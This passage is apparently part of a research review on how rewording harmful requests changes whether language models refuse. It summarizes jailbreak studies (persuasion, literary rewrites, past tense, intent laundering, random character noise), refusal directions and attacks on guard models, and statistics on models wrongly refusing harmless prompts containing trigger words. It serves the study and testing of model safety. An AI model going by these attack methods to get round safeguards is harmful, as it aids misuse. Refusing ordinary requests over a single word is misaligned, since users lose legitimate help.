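Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used a different method and also found that MLPs matter most. They took two pairs of models, each with a safety-trained model and a counterpart without that training, and copied selected parameters from the first into the second. In one pair, the recipient refused 27 of 30 harmful AdvBench prompts when they copied the MLP parameters and 10 when they copied the attention parameters. Across both pairs and three sets of harmful prompts, copying the MLP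 parameters transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention parameters. However, MLPs usually contain most of a model's parameters, so copying them also changes more of the network.

Zong and colleagues found that layers 8 to 11 transferred refusal best, but in the other study, much later layers produced most of the shift in Qwen3.5-4B. The two studies used different models and addressed different questions. A middle layer may detect something that a safety-trained model needs in order to refuse, and later layers may turn it into the refusal. Testing both methods on the same model would show whether this is right.

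### Earlier work on refusal directions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the activations lowered refusal of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

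Comparing harmful and harmless instructions can't show whether the direction responds to topic, purpose or vocabulary, because the instructions differ in all three. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of vocabulary by keeping the request the same and changing only an added word. The two methods may find different directions.

More than one direction can control refusal, so a direction that does may not be the only one the model uses. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and responses to incomplete requests. In the model they examined most closely, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly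 affected how the model phrased the refusal.

A model may also represent harm separately from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding a question after each harmless instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. Moving the activations along a "harmfulness direction" tended to change the model's answer from no to yes. Moving them along the refusal direction generally didn't, even though it made the model refuse ordinary instructions. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation in five model families, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions were furthest apart in the late layers.

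Another possible reason harm rose so little after a synonym swap is that the milder word mainly weakens the refusal signal, so the model may still represent the request as harmful and answer cautiously. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure a harmfulness direction, so this remains a hypothesis.

Models may also differ in what their refusals depend on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm and only a little on the broader moral information that the model used to judge right and wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal appeared to depend on both. Changing a single word might more easily sway a model that relies on the narrow signal, but the study didn't test rewordings.

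### The first tokens of a response

The end of the prompt matters so much because the model then chooses the first token of its reply, and that choice can greatly affect the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response to 96.1% of harmful test instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When it had to continue from a stock refusal opening, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening.

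A base model can therefore continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training only needs to make a refusal's opening words more likely. Qi and colleagues found that the trained models differed from their base versions mostly in the first few tokens of a response.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training has this effect. If p is the probability that the model already gives a wanted token, supervised training pushes that token's score up in proportion to

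1 − p

If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.95, the push is only 0.05, so most of the learning happens at the start of the response. The contrast is less extreme in practice. In the two base models Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of later tokens leveled off around 0.5, so they still provide some training signal.

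Replacing one word can change a whole response when the model is close to evenly split between opening with a refusal and opening another way. A small shift at the end of the prompt can then decide which opening it produces, and the rest of the response tends to follow. Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen3.5-4B, almost all the effect of changing the activations came from the last token before the reply.

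But few lost refusals turned into harmful answers, which suggests that the opening of a response is not the only safeguard. The models in the synonym study are also newer than those Qi and colleagues examined, and their developers may have trained them to stay cautious later in a response.

### How training can tie refusal to a word

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training creates the direction they found. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3 before and after the later training stages, using a refusal direction like that of Arditi and colleagues. The direction's cosine similarity with its closest counterpart in the base model was only 0.155, which suggests that most of it formed during those stages.

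Kim and Kim directly tested the link between refusals and individual words. In a variant of their experiment described earlier, they removed the stock refusals from the 256 safety examples, leaving only the explanations. They then made five versions of this data. In each version, they added a stock refusal to the start of about 51 responses, only where the prompt contained a particular keyword. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with 50 harmless prompts containing each keyword.

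| Keyword in the harmless prompt | No stock refusals | Stock refusals tied to this keyword | Stock refusals tied to another keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

In all five cases, compliance was lowest for the keyword that had been paired with stock refusals. Some of the differences are small, since 6 percentage points on 50 prompts is three prompts. Most of the drop for "money" occurred regardless of which keyword was paired with refusals, so it wasn't specific to that word. Still, the experiment shows that a few dozen training examples can make a model more likely to refuse prompts containing one word.

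Training on stock refusals also changed which parts of a prompt most influenced the first token of the response. Kim and Kim measured this influence by removing single words from prompts and recording how much the probabilities for the first token changed. They then classified the most influential parts of 79 harmless XSTest prompts. In the model trained with stock refusals, these were isolated risky words for 48 of the prompts. In the model trained only on explanations, they were meaningful parts of the request for 78 of them.

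Refusal can depend on several words together. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested a safety-trained model on harmless versions of its harmful training prompts, such as a request for steps to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". In one training setup, the model refused 71.4% of these and 70.6% of close paraphrases, but only 45.4% of looser rewrites that dropped details such as the filing cabinet. The close paraphrases kept the main objects and actions, so refusal may have depended on those as a group. If so, changing one word would have had little effect.

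### Closed models, other languages and human checks

All eight models in the synonym study have openly available weights and no more than 27 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may respond differently. The researchers also turned off the step-by-step reasoning that Qwen3.5 models can produce before answering. Reasoning first might reduce the effect of an alarming word, or it might produce new reasons to refuse.

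Some indirect evidence suggests that word sensitivity isn't confined to small open models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a cyber-defense competition, using three models, including a frontier one. It reports that the models refused 30.5% of legitimate requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. These figures pool the three models, and the prompts may also have differed in other ways.

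The synonym study used only English prompts. A word and its translation can differ in tone and in how often they appear in safety training, so the results may not carry over to other languages.

Models rather than people checked the meaning of the rewordings and labeled the responses. Three judge models agreed closely about which responses were refusals, but the researchers measured that agreement only for Qwen3.5-4B. Human review of a sample of the harmful prompts would help most, because the estimated drop in refusals depends heavily on which rewordings count as the same request.

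## Why freer rewrites produce much larger drops

Back-translation barely changed average refusal rates in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but other studies report that rewriting harmful requests raises the share that models answer by tens of percentage points. Most of these studies rewrote the requests much more freely than back-translation does. Their rewrites may argue that the model should answer, ask for the answer in an unusual form, or turn the request into literature. Some studies also count a request as answered if the model answers any one of many versions. A large increase can therefore come from the new wording, something else the rewrite added, or how the study counted answers.

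### From questions and misspellings to persuasion

Xie and colleagues designed SORRY-Bench in 2024 partly to separate different kinds of change. All 440 of its original requests are commands, in the form of "Write a guide to pruning roses." The researchers made 20 altered versions of each: six in different writing styles, five that add persuasion, four in code and five in other languages. They sent every version once to each of eight models and recorded how often each model complied. The table shows the change in compliance from the original wording, in percentage points.

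| Change to the request | Average of eight models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Phrased as a question | −4 | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | +1 | −11 to +12 |
| Misspellings | +3 | −2 to +12 |
| Uncommon dialect | +5 | −4 to +14 |
| Role play | +11 | −4 to +30 |
| Technical terms | +14 | +8 to +19 |
| Persuasion (five kinds) | +38 | 0 to +67 |
| Translation (five languages) | +4 | −58 to +60 |
| Encoding (four kinds) | −33 | −68 to +16 |

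Phrasing requests as questions made six of the eight models refuse slightly more. In three of those six, compliance fell by only one percentage point (four or five requests). The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so a drop that small could easily be chance. Technical terms raised compliance in every model. Persuasion raised it in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and technique.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. Most models couldn't read the encoded requests and replied with nonsense, which counted as refusal. GPT-4o's compliance rose by 12 and 16 points with two of the encodings, possibly because it could read them. The average effect of translation is small, but it combines large effects in opposite directions. Translating requests into three less widely used languages raised compliance by 55 to 60 points in Gemma-7B but lowered it by 28 to 58 points in Mistral-7B, which struggled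 with those languages.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (November 2026) applied the same 20 changes to 17 systems. Nine were individual models, and the other eight were four sizes of Qwen3, each tested with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The table gives compliance rates for seven of the 17 systems.

| Model | Original wording | Writing styles (average) | Persuasion (average) | Highest of the 20 |
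|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 17.0% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 45.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 47.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 34.2% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 39.0% | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 83.0% | 87.7% | 97.1% | 98.0% |

In the three commercial models, the writing styles raised compliance by an average of 0.4 to 2.3 points, about as small as the change in refusal from back-translation. Persuasion raised compliance by about 25 points in Claude Opus 4.8 and 27 in Claude Sonnet 5, but not at all in GPT-5.5. In 2024, it had raised GPT-4o's compliance by more than 50 points, so OpenAI's newer model seems much less susceptible. A filter outside the model may partly explain this. With the original wording, OpenAI's service blocked 37 of the 440 requests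 and returned no text for another 54.

An average over all 20 changes would have hidden the effect of persuasion. For Claude Opus 4.8, average compliance was 21.0%, lower than for the original wording, even though compliance reached 58.5% in one style. The encoded requests pull the average down because software decodes each answer before the judge reads it, which turns an answer in plain English into gibberish that counts as non-compliance. As Latif and colleagues point out, a low score on an encoded request doesn't show that the model refused it.

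They also warn that answers to the original and altered requests may not have been generated and scored with the same settings, so differences of a few points mean little. Not every compliant answer is dangerous, since SORRY-Bench includes topics such as legal advice that some developers allow.

### Asking for an answer in a particular style

Many benchmark requests specify a form for the answer. In the harmless request "Create a list of healthy snacks", "Create a list of" sets the style and "healthy snacks" is the subject. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, removed such style wording from 2,134 harmful requests in seven benchmarks and gave both versions to 36 models. The attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the judge counts as answered harmfully) was higher with the style wording than without it for 32 of the 36 models.

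The two versions aren't quite equivalent, because the words "healthy snacks" alone aren't a specific request. A model could respond harmlessly to a bare phrase simply because the user's intent is unclear. A second experiment suggests that this ambiguity explains only a small part of the effect. The researchers added six styles to 50 harmful subjects and compared each result with the bare subject.

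| Style of answer | Average rise in attack success | Models with a rise (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| List | 1.5 points | not clear |
| Code function | 3.5 points | 20 |
| Legal document | 5.1 points | 16 |
| Poem | 10.2 points | 19 |
| News story | 13.4 points | 23 |
| Shakespearean English | 28.7 points | 31 |

All six styles turn the bare subject into a full request, but asking for a list raised attack success less than asking for Shakespearean English did. This suggests that vagueness isn't the main reason for the low attack success rate on bare subjects.

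One possible reason is that models learn to associate certain formats with harmless tasks. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless examples in one style, the model became more likely to answer harmful requests in the same style. This happened even when the test requests worded the request for a list differently from the training examples, so the model had learned more than a fixed phrase. Adding some refusals in that style to the training data countered the effect. Linking a style to harmless tasks is the reverse of the refusal triggers described earlier, where models link harmless wording to refusals.

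### Rewriting the whole prompt

The largest differences come from studies that rewrote the entire prompt. For *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark, and had a language model rewrite them in five literary or scholarly styles. Across 31 models, the attack success rate rose from 3.84% with the original wording to 55.75% after rewriting. Rates for the individual styles ranged from about 37% to 65%.

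The rate varied even more between models, from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's models averaged 16.7% on the rewritten requests, 14 points above their rate on the originals. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 reached 74.1%, a rise of 72.5 points. On the original wording, the two developers' rates were only about a point apart, at roughly 3% and 2%, so a benchmark with only that wording would have made them look almost equally safe.

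The benchmarks may be part of the problem. Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench overuse alarming language that someone with bad intentions would avoid, such as "without getting caught". They also found many near-duplicate requests. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much more varied, with 16% duplicates at that threshold.

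Golchin and Wetter had only 207 AdvBench requests left after removing duplicates at a threshold of 0.9. They then had a language model rewrite the requests without the alarming language and tested ten models on each benchmark. When a rewrite failed, they tried new versions.

| Benchmark | Original wording | First rewrite | After further rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% (two more rounds) |
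| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% (four more rounds) |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% (three more rounds) |

Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming language largely drives refusals. But their rewrites also moved requests into invented settings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from that of the setting. The synonym study by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the words, and it found that replacing one sensitive word raised harmful responses by at most 4 points. Removing every alarming word would probably have a larger effect, and the two studies tested different models. Still, the gap between 4 points and 70 or more suggests that the change of setting contributed a great deal.

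### Whether the meaning shifted

A rewrite that changes a request's meaning can make the request harmless, or it can keep the harmful request and add something to it. In the second case, the model's answer may be a real failure, but it no longer shows the effect of wording alone.

Golchin and Wetter guarded against the first problem by judging responses against the harm in the original request. They counted a rewrite as successful only if the response was unsafe and its details were usable in the real world. About 98% to 100% of the unsafe responses had usable details, so a loss of harmful meaning probably accounts for little of the rise, provided the judge was accurate.

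The evidence is weaker for the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. Galisai and colleagues tried to keep each harmful goal the same, but they don't report how many rewrites did so. Faulty rewordings caused many of the apparent failures in the mixed-method study described earlier, but they probably explain a smaller share here, because there are so many apparent failures. If a fifth of the rewrites had become harmless, and the judges had wrongly counted every answer to them as unsafe, that would account for 20 of the 52 points.

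The second problem is that nearly all the rewrites behind the large results change more than the wording. Literary rewrites also give the model a substitute task, such as interpreting a text. Persuasive rewrites add a reason to comply, which may change what the model infers about the user. A model that gives harmful help because of such a reason has still failed, but a plain paraphrase would not test for that weakness.

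In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2025) compared plain paraphrases of 100 harmful requests with related questions, which could include details that the original lacked. They generated about 1,000 of each per request and designed neither set to get past a model's refusals. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 2.2% of the paraphrases and 3.6% of the related questions.

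The added details didn't increase harmful answers from every model. GPT-3.5 answered 29% of the original requests harmfully, 26% of the paraphrases and 12% of the related questions. This may be because a model with weak refusals will answer almost any direct version of a request, while a related question may move away from the harmful subject.

The researchers also measured how similar each question was to the original. The attack success rate for GPT-3.5 fell as they required greater similarity, which fits the idea that a freer rewrite has a larger effect. However, a stricter requirement also leaves fewer questions per request, and so fewer chances for one to succeed. Some of the fall would therefore have occurred even if similarity made no difference.

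### Whether researchers selected rewrites that work

A study that keeps only the successful rewrites will report a high success rate even if rewriting rarely works. Such selection doesn't explain the main results above. Galisai and colleagues wrote their prompts without reference to any particular model and gave each model a single chance to respond. Golchin and Wetter did use earlier failures to improve later versions, but the first rewrite raised the rate by 69 to 85 points, and later rounds added only 9 to 13.

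Reporting the highest of many scores is a milder form of selection. If a model's true compliance rate were 17% in all 20 SORRY-Bench styles, with 440 requests per style, chance alone could put the highest score about 3 points above the average. Chance might explain part of GPT-5.5's rise from 17.0% to 26.1%, but very little of Claude Opus 4.8's rise from 23.2% to 58.5%. Latif and colleagues describe these highest scores as results for the most effective styles tested, not as estimates of how often a model fails in use.

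Researchers can also select the kind of rewrite before a study begins. Xie and colleagues took their persuasion techniques from earlier research on attacks. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* extends two earlier papers by the same group that found high success rates for poems and tales. A style with no effect would be less likely to become the subject of a benchmark. The 55.75% therefore describes styles that the researchers had good reason to expect would work, and a random sample of unusual prose might have a much smaller effect. Xiao and colleagues ran a controlled test of six styles from common writing tasks, such as news and legal documents, and four of them raised attack success by about 10 points or less.

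### How many attempts count

Allowing more attempts raises the success rate in the same way that adding wordings raises a union rate. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The following table shows three invented cases, each with an average 5% chance of getting an answer per attempt.

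| Attempts per request | Every request has a 5% chance | Half have a 10% chance, half have none | 5% always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 5% |

To predict the success rate for 20 attempts, a tester therefore needs to know both the rate for a single attempt and how the successes are spread across requests.

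Addepalli and colleagues published enough detail to show this for GPT-4o. The table gives the share of the 100 requests that met each standard.

| Successes required, out of 1,000 prompts | Paraphrases | Related questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 67% | 89% |
| At least 10 | 38% | 68% |
| At least 100 | 6% | 8% |

The same paraphrases thus produce an attack success rate of 67% if one success in 1,000 is enough, and 2.2% if every prompt counts equally. The lower figure fits the small average effects in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The higher figure, like a union rate, shows what a very persistent user could achieve.

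The successes were also unevenly spread across requests. A third of the requests never succeeded in 1,000 attempts, though practically all of them would have succeeded at least once if every paraphrase had had the same independent 2.2% chance.

The researchers also sent GPT-4o each original request 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. Only 3% of the requests received a harmful answer at least once. This control had a tenth as many attempts as the paraphrase test, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that random variation accounts for only part of the 67%.

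In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that putting requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 57% with one attempt. With 20 attempts, the rate reached 88%, or 65% under a different judge.

### Whether the judge was lenient

Galisai and colleagues used three models as judges and took the majority verdict. They gave the judges only the response, not the request, and instructed them to label uncertain cases as unsafe.

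These instructions could have raised the rate for the rewritten requests much more than the rate for the originals, because a long interpretation of a literary text may leave a lot of room for uncertainty, while a short, plain refusal leaves none. The low rate of 3.84% for the original wording therefore doesn't show that the instructions did little harm. The large differences between models suggest that the instructions didn't make every response look unsafe. Human labels for a sample of responses to each wording would show how many of the 52 points depend on them.

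Persuasive rewrites cause a similar difficulty. When Xie and colleagues had people label responses, they found that a model sometimes answered a persuasive request with a list that looked like compliance but didn't provide what the user wanted. They included such cases in their judge's training data. The trained judge agreed well with people, with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.37 for searching for refusal phrases.

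The choice of judge can also raise or lower all the measured rates. On the original SORRY-Bench requests, Latif and colleagues measured a rate of 17.0% for GPT-5.5 with the benchmark's own judge and 3.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 23.2% and 5.5%. The benchmark's judge checks whether a response gives substantial help with the request, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers scored the altered requests only with the benchmark's judge, so the 58.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 should be compared with 23.2%, not 5.5%. We don't know how far the rate would have risen with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

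A judge's errors also add up over the many attempts in a union rate. If a judge randomly mislabeled 0.1% of safe responses as unsafe, about 63% of requests would appear to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, which is close to the 67% that Addepalli and colleagues report for paraphrases. But such rare errors would almost never produce ten apparent successes for the same request, so the finding that 38% of requests reached ten is much more reliable.

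Other results hold up under different judges. Xiao and colleagues repeated their comparison of 36 models using two guard models as judges and found closely matching trends. Golchin and Wetter required usable details in responses to the rewritten requests but not to the originals, and still found rises of 69 points or more despite this stricter standard.

The two SORRY-Bench studies provide the clearest comparison, because each used one judge and one attempt per version for both mild and drastic changes. For Claude Opus 4.8, the writing styles raised compliance by an average of 0.4 points, while persuasion raised it by an average of 24.7. Extra attempts can't explain that difference, and a lenient judge could explain it only if it made more mistakes on responses to persuasive requests. The model more likely responded to the persuasive arguments, which a plain paraphrase doesn't contain.

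## Whether smaller models are more fragile

A model is fragile if rewording a request changes whether it refuses. Small models often answer harmful requests that larger ones refuse. This is unsafe, but it isn't fragility if they answer the request in every wording.

Evidence on whether smaller models are more fragile is mixed. In the most direct comparison, replacing one word in a harmful prompt reduced refusals more in small models than in large ones. Other tests on the same models suggest the opposite, and differences in training often matter more than differences in size.

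### One family at five sizes

Zhang and colleagues replaced one word in harmful prompts that models had refused, and tested the same rewordings on five sizes of Qwen3.5. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Harmful OR-Bench prompts | Unsafe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 15.7 (12.3–19.1) | 16.4 (5.4–27.8) |
| 2B | 19.5 (15.8–23.1) | 17.8 (7.5–28.3) |
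| 4B | 11.4 (8.4–14.3) | 24.2 (13.8–35.6) |
| 9B | 9.1 (6.6–11.8) | 21.4 (12.2–31.5) |
| 27B | 7.6 (5.0–10.3) | 24.2 (13.5–35.8) |

On the OR-Bench prompts, refusal fell less with each increase in model size from 2B upward, and the drop for the 27B model was less than half that for the 2B model. The results for 0.8B and 2B are too close to rank. On the XSTest prompts, refusal fell more for the three larger models than for the two smaller ones. But this test started from only 100 prompts, and all five intervals overlap, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

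The OR-Bench comparison isn't perfectly matched either. The researchers tested each model only on the harmful prompts it had refused, which were 445 of 655 for the 0.8B model and 623 for the 27B model, so the averages cover different sets of prompts. They also used Qwen3.5-4B to choose which word to replace, and a different word might have had a larger effect on the other sizes.

When small models stopped refusing a reworded prompt, they usually did not give a harmful answer instead. The share of harmful responses rose by 2.6 percentage points in the 2B model and by 1.0 point or less in the three larger ones. It did not rise in the 0.8B model, which already gave many harmful answers.

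Two other experiments on the same model family showed a different pattern. One replaced a word in harmless OR-Bench prompts. The other added an unrelated harm word to harmful prompts and used the same texts for every model.

| Model | Harmless prompts: refusal before | Fall after replacing a word | Harmful prompts: refusal before | Rise after adding a harm word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 33.1% | 14.5 points | 10% | 10 points |
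| 2B | 62.9% | 24.6 points | 22% | 38 points |
| 4B | 92.9% | 27.8 points | 22% | 37 points |
| 9B | 93.7% | 23.2 points | 17% | 46 points |
| 27B | 89.7% | 28.7 points | 22% | 49 points |

In both experiments, the smallest model changed least and the largest changed most. The 0.8B model initially refused only a third of the harmless prompts, so its refusal rate had less room to fall. That can't explain its smaller change in the last column, where its refusal rate could have risen by up to 90 points.

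### Surveys of small models

The largest survey, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), tested 59 small models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, and two larger models for comparison. It used 70 harmful questions and 12 tests, one of which sent the questions unaltered. In that test, 37.3% of the small models answered more than half of the questions harmfully.

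Model size was a poor predictor of how often attacks succeeded. The rank correlation between size and average attack success rate was +0.11, where 0 means no relationship, and it was not statistically significant. Some attacks worked better on larger models, probably because a model must be fairly capable to follow them.

The results within families, shown here for the unaltered questions, don't agree on a direction either.

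| Family | Harmful answers, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| StableLM 2 (chat versions) | 1.6B: 75.7%; 12B: 18.6% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 35.7%; 1.7B: 24.3%; 4B: 22.9%; 14B: 20.0% |
| H2O-Danube3 | 0.5B: 62.9%; 4B: 48.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 21.4%; 3B: 27.1% |
| SmolLM | 0.135B: 48.6%; 0.36B: 68.6%; 1.7B: 71.4% |

The difference for Llama 3.2 is four questions, but larger SmolLM models clearly did worse than smaller ones. A model with 135 million parameters may struggle to write an answer that a judge would recognize as harmful. Wang and colleagues found that harmful answers from weaker model families were often repetitive and lacked detail, so these rates probably overstate how useful the answers would be.

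None of the 12 tests used a plain paraphrase. In the closest one, a language model rewrote each question persuasively. This raised the rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 42.6% in the 12B StableLM model but lowered it from 75.7% to 50.3% in the 1.6B model. The rewording therefore made only the larger model less safe, although the smaller one still had a higher rate of harmful answers.

The SORRY-Bench results of Latif and colleagues offer better evidence on mild rewording. Changing the writing style raised compliance by an average of 11 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 6 points in Qwen2.5-3B, compared with at most 2.3 points in the three commercial models. This fits the idea that small models are more fragile, but two small models are too few to establish a trend, and the commercial models also differ from them in training.

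### Random changes to the text

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested 17 open models, now several generations old, on 450 SORRY-Bench requests to which they had added random errors. They inserted a string of random characters, or added, deleted or replaced individual characters, altering about 5% of the text. They made 25 altered versions of each request for each of six kinds of change.

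The researchers counted a request as answered if the share of compliant responses among the 25 exceeded a small threshold, which they set using human labels. The measure therefore resembles the share of requests that received at least one compliant response. They tried the unaltered request only once, at temperature 0.

The paper concludes that larger models tend to be safer, with exceptions. Determining whether they are also less fragile requires subtracting the rate for unaltered requests from the rate for altered ones.

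| Model | Unaltered | Altered (average of six kinds) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 24.2% | 9.1 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.0% | 21.5% | 7.5 points |
| Phi 3 Mini (3.8B) | 20.2% | 38.3% | 18.1 points |
| Phi 3 Small (7B) | 16.7% | 30.2% | 13.5 points |
| Phi 3 Medium (14B) | 29.1% | 48.2% | 19.1 points |
| Qwen 2 0.5B | 48.0% | 71.4% | 23.4 points |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 34.2% | 48.2% | 14.0 points |
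| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 61.1% | 14.4 points |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 55.6% | 14.3 points |
| Vicuna 13B | 32.0% | 46.2% | 14.2 points |

Much of the apparent advantage of larger models disappears after accounting for how often each model complied with the unaltered requests. Qwen 2 0.5B complied with altered requests 23.2 percentage points more often than the 1.5B version, but the gap was already 13.8 points with the unaltered requests. The two Vicuna models' compliance rates differ by more than 9 points, but the changes affected both models equally. In the Phi 3 family, the largest model was both the least safe and the most affected. Only Qwen 2 0.5B stands out as more fragile than the larger models in its family.

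Comparisons across families don't show a strong effect of size either. The average rise was just under 5 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost certainly a much smaller model. Random errors also test something different from paraphrase, because the model has to recover the meaning of a damaged sentence.

### Commercial models and guard models

Zhou and colleagues sent each harmful request in five wordings. The models they tested included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the cheaper, faster versions and are presumably smaller.

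The newly unsafe share was 9.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.0% for GPT-4o, a gap of only eight requests. Most of GPT-4o-mini's newly unsafe requests were unsafe in Chinese translation, so the gap may have more to do with language than with phrasing. In the Gemini pair, the larger model had the higher share, with 13.0% for Pro and 5.4% for Flash. That gap is 28 requests, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Random variation could explain it only if that variation were much larger than in the two models the researchers checked for it.

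Larger versions also did worse in a test of guard models, which are separate classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
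| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 62.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 54.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 48.4% |

Nearly two thirds of the prompts were harmful, so overall accuracy favors models that block more. The 1B Llama Guard blocked more than a third of the harmless prompts, while the 8B version blocked under 3%. If harmful and harmless prompts counted equally, the 1B version's accuracy would be 60.9% and the 8B version's 59.6%. ShieldGemma 2B would keep a larger lead over the 9B version, at 69.6% to 64.1%.

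These scores measure accuracy, not fragility. Young also compared accuracy on prompts from public datasets with accuracy on 145 newly written ones, many of which presented a harmful purpose as ordinary business or research. Accuracy was lower on the new prompts by 39 points for ShieldGemma 2B and 28 for ShieldGemma 9B, and by 10 points for Llama Guard 3 1B and 26 for Llama Guard 3 8B. The smaller model therefore had the larger drop in the ShieldGemma family but the smaller drop in the Llama Guard family. The new prompts weren't rewordings of the public ones, so differences in topic and difficulty also affect these figures.

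One test did vary only the wording, though in the guard's instructions. Across seven instruction templates, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard 8B's stayed within 1.0 point, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama Guard 3 1B stayed within 3.3 points and Nemotron 8B varied by 6.8. With its worst template, ShieldGemma 2B scored below the 54.7% the 9B version scored in the main test.

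### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues separated the effect of size from that of safety training more carefully than the surveys could, by using models with no safety training. They trained each size of two base model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, to classify texts such as film reviews and emails. They then added short strings of tokens to the inputs and counted how often a correct label became wrong.

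The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. On spam detection, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the model easier to fool. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

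The results were more regular for the safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 14B. When the researchers added such strings to harmful questions, the attack success rate fell steadily as model size increased. They counted only questions that a model had initially refused, so the trend doesn't simply reflect small models answering more questions from the start. But the added strings were not rewordings, and this part of the study covered only one model family.

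### Weaker recognition of meaning

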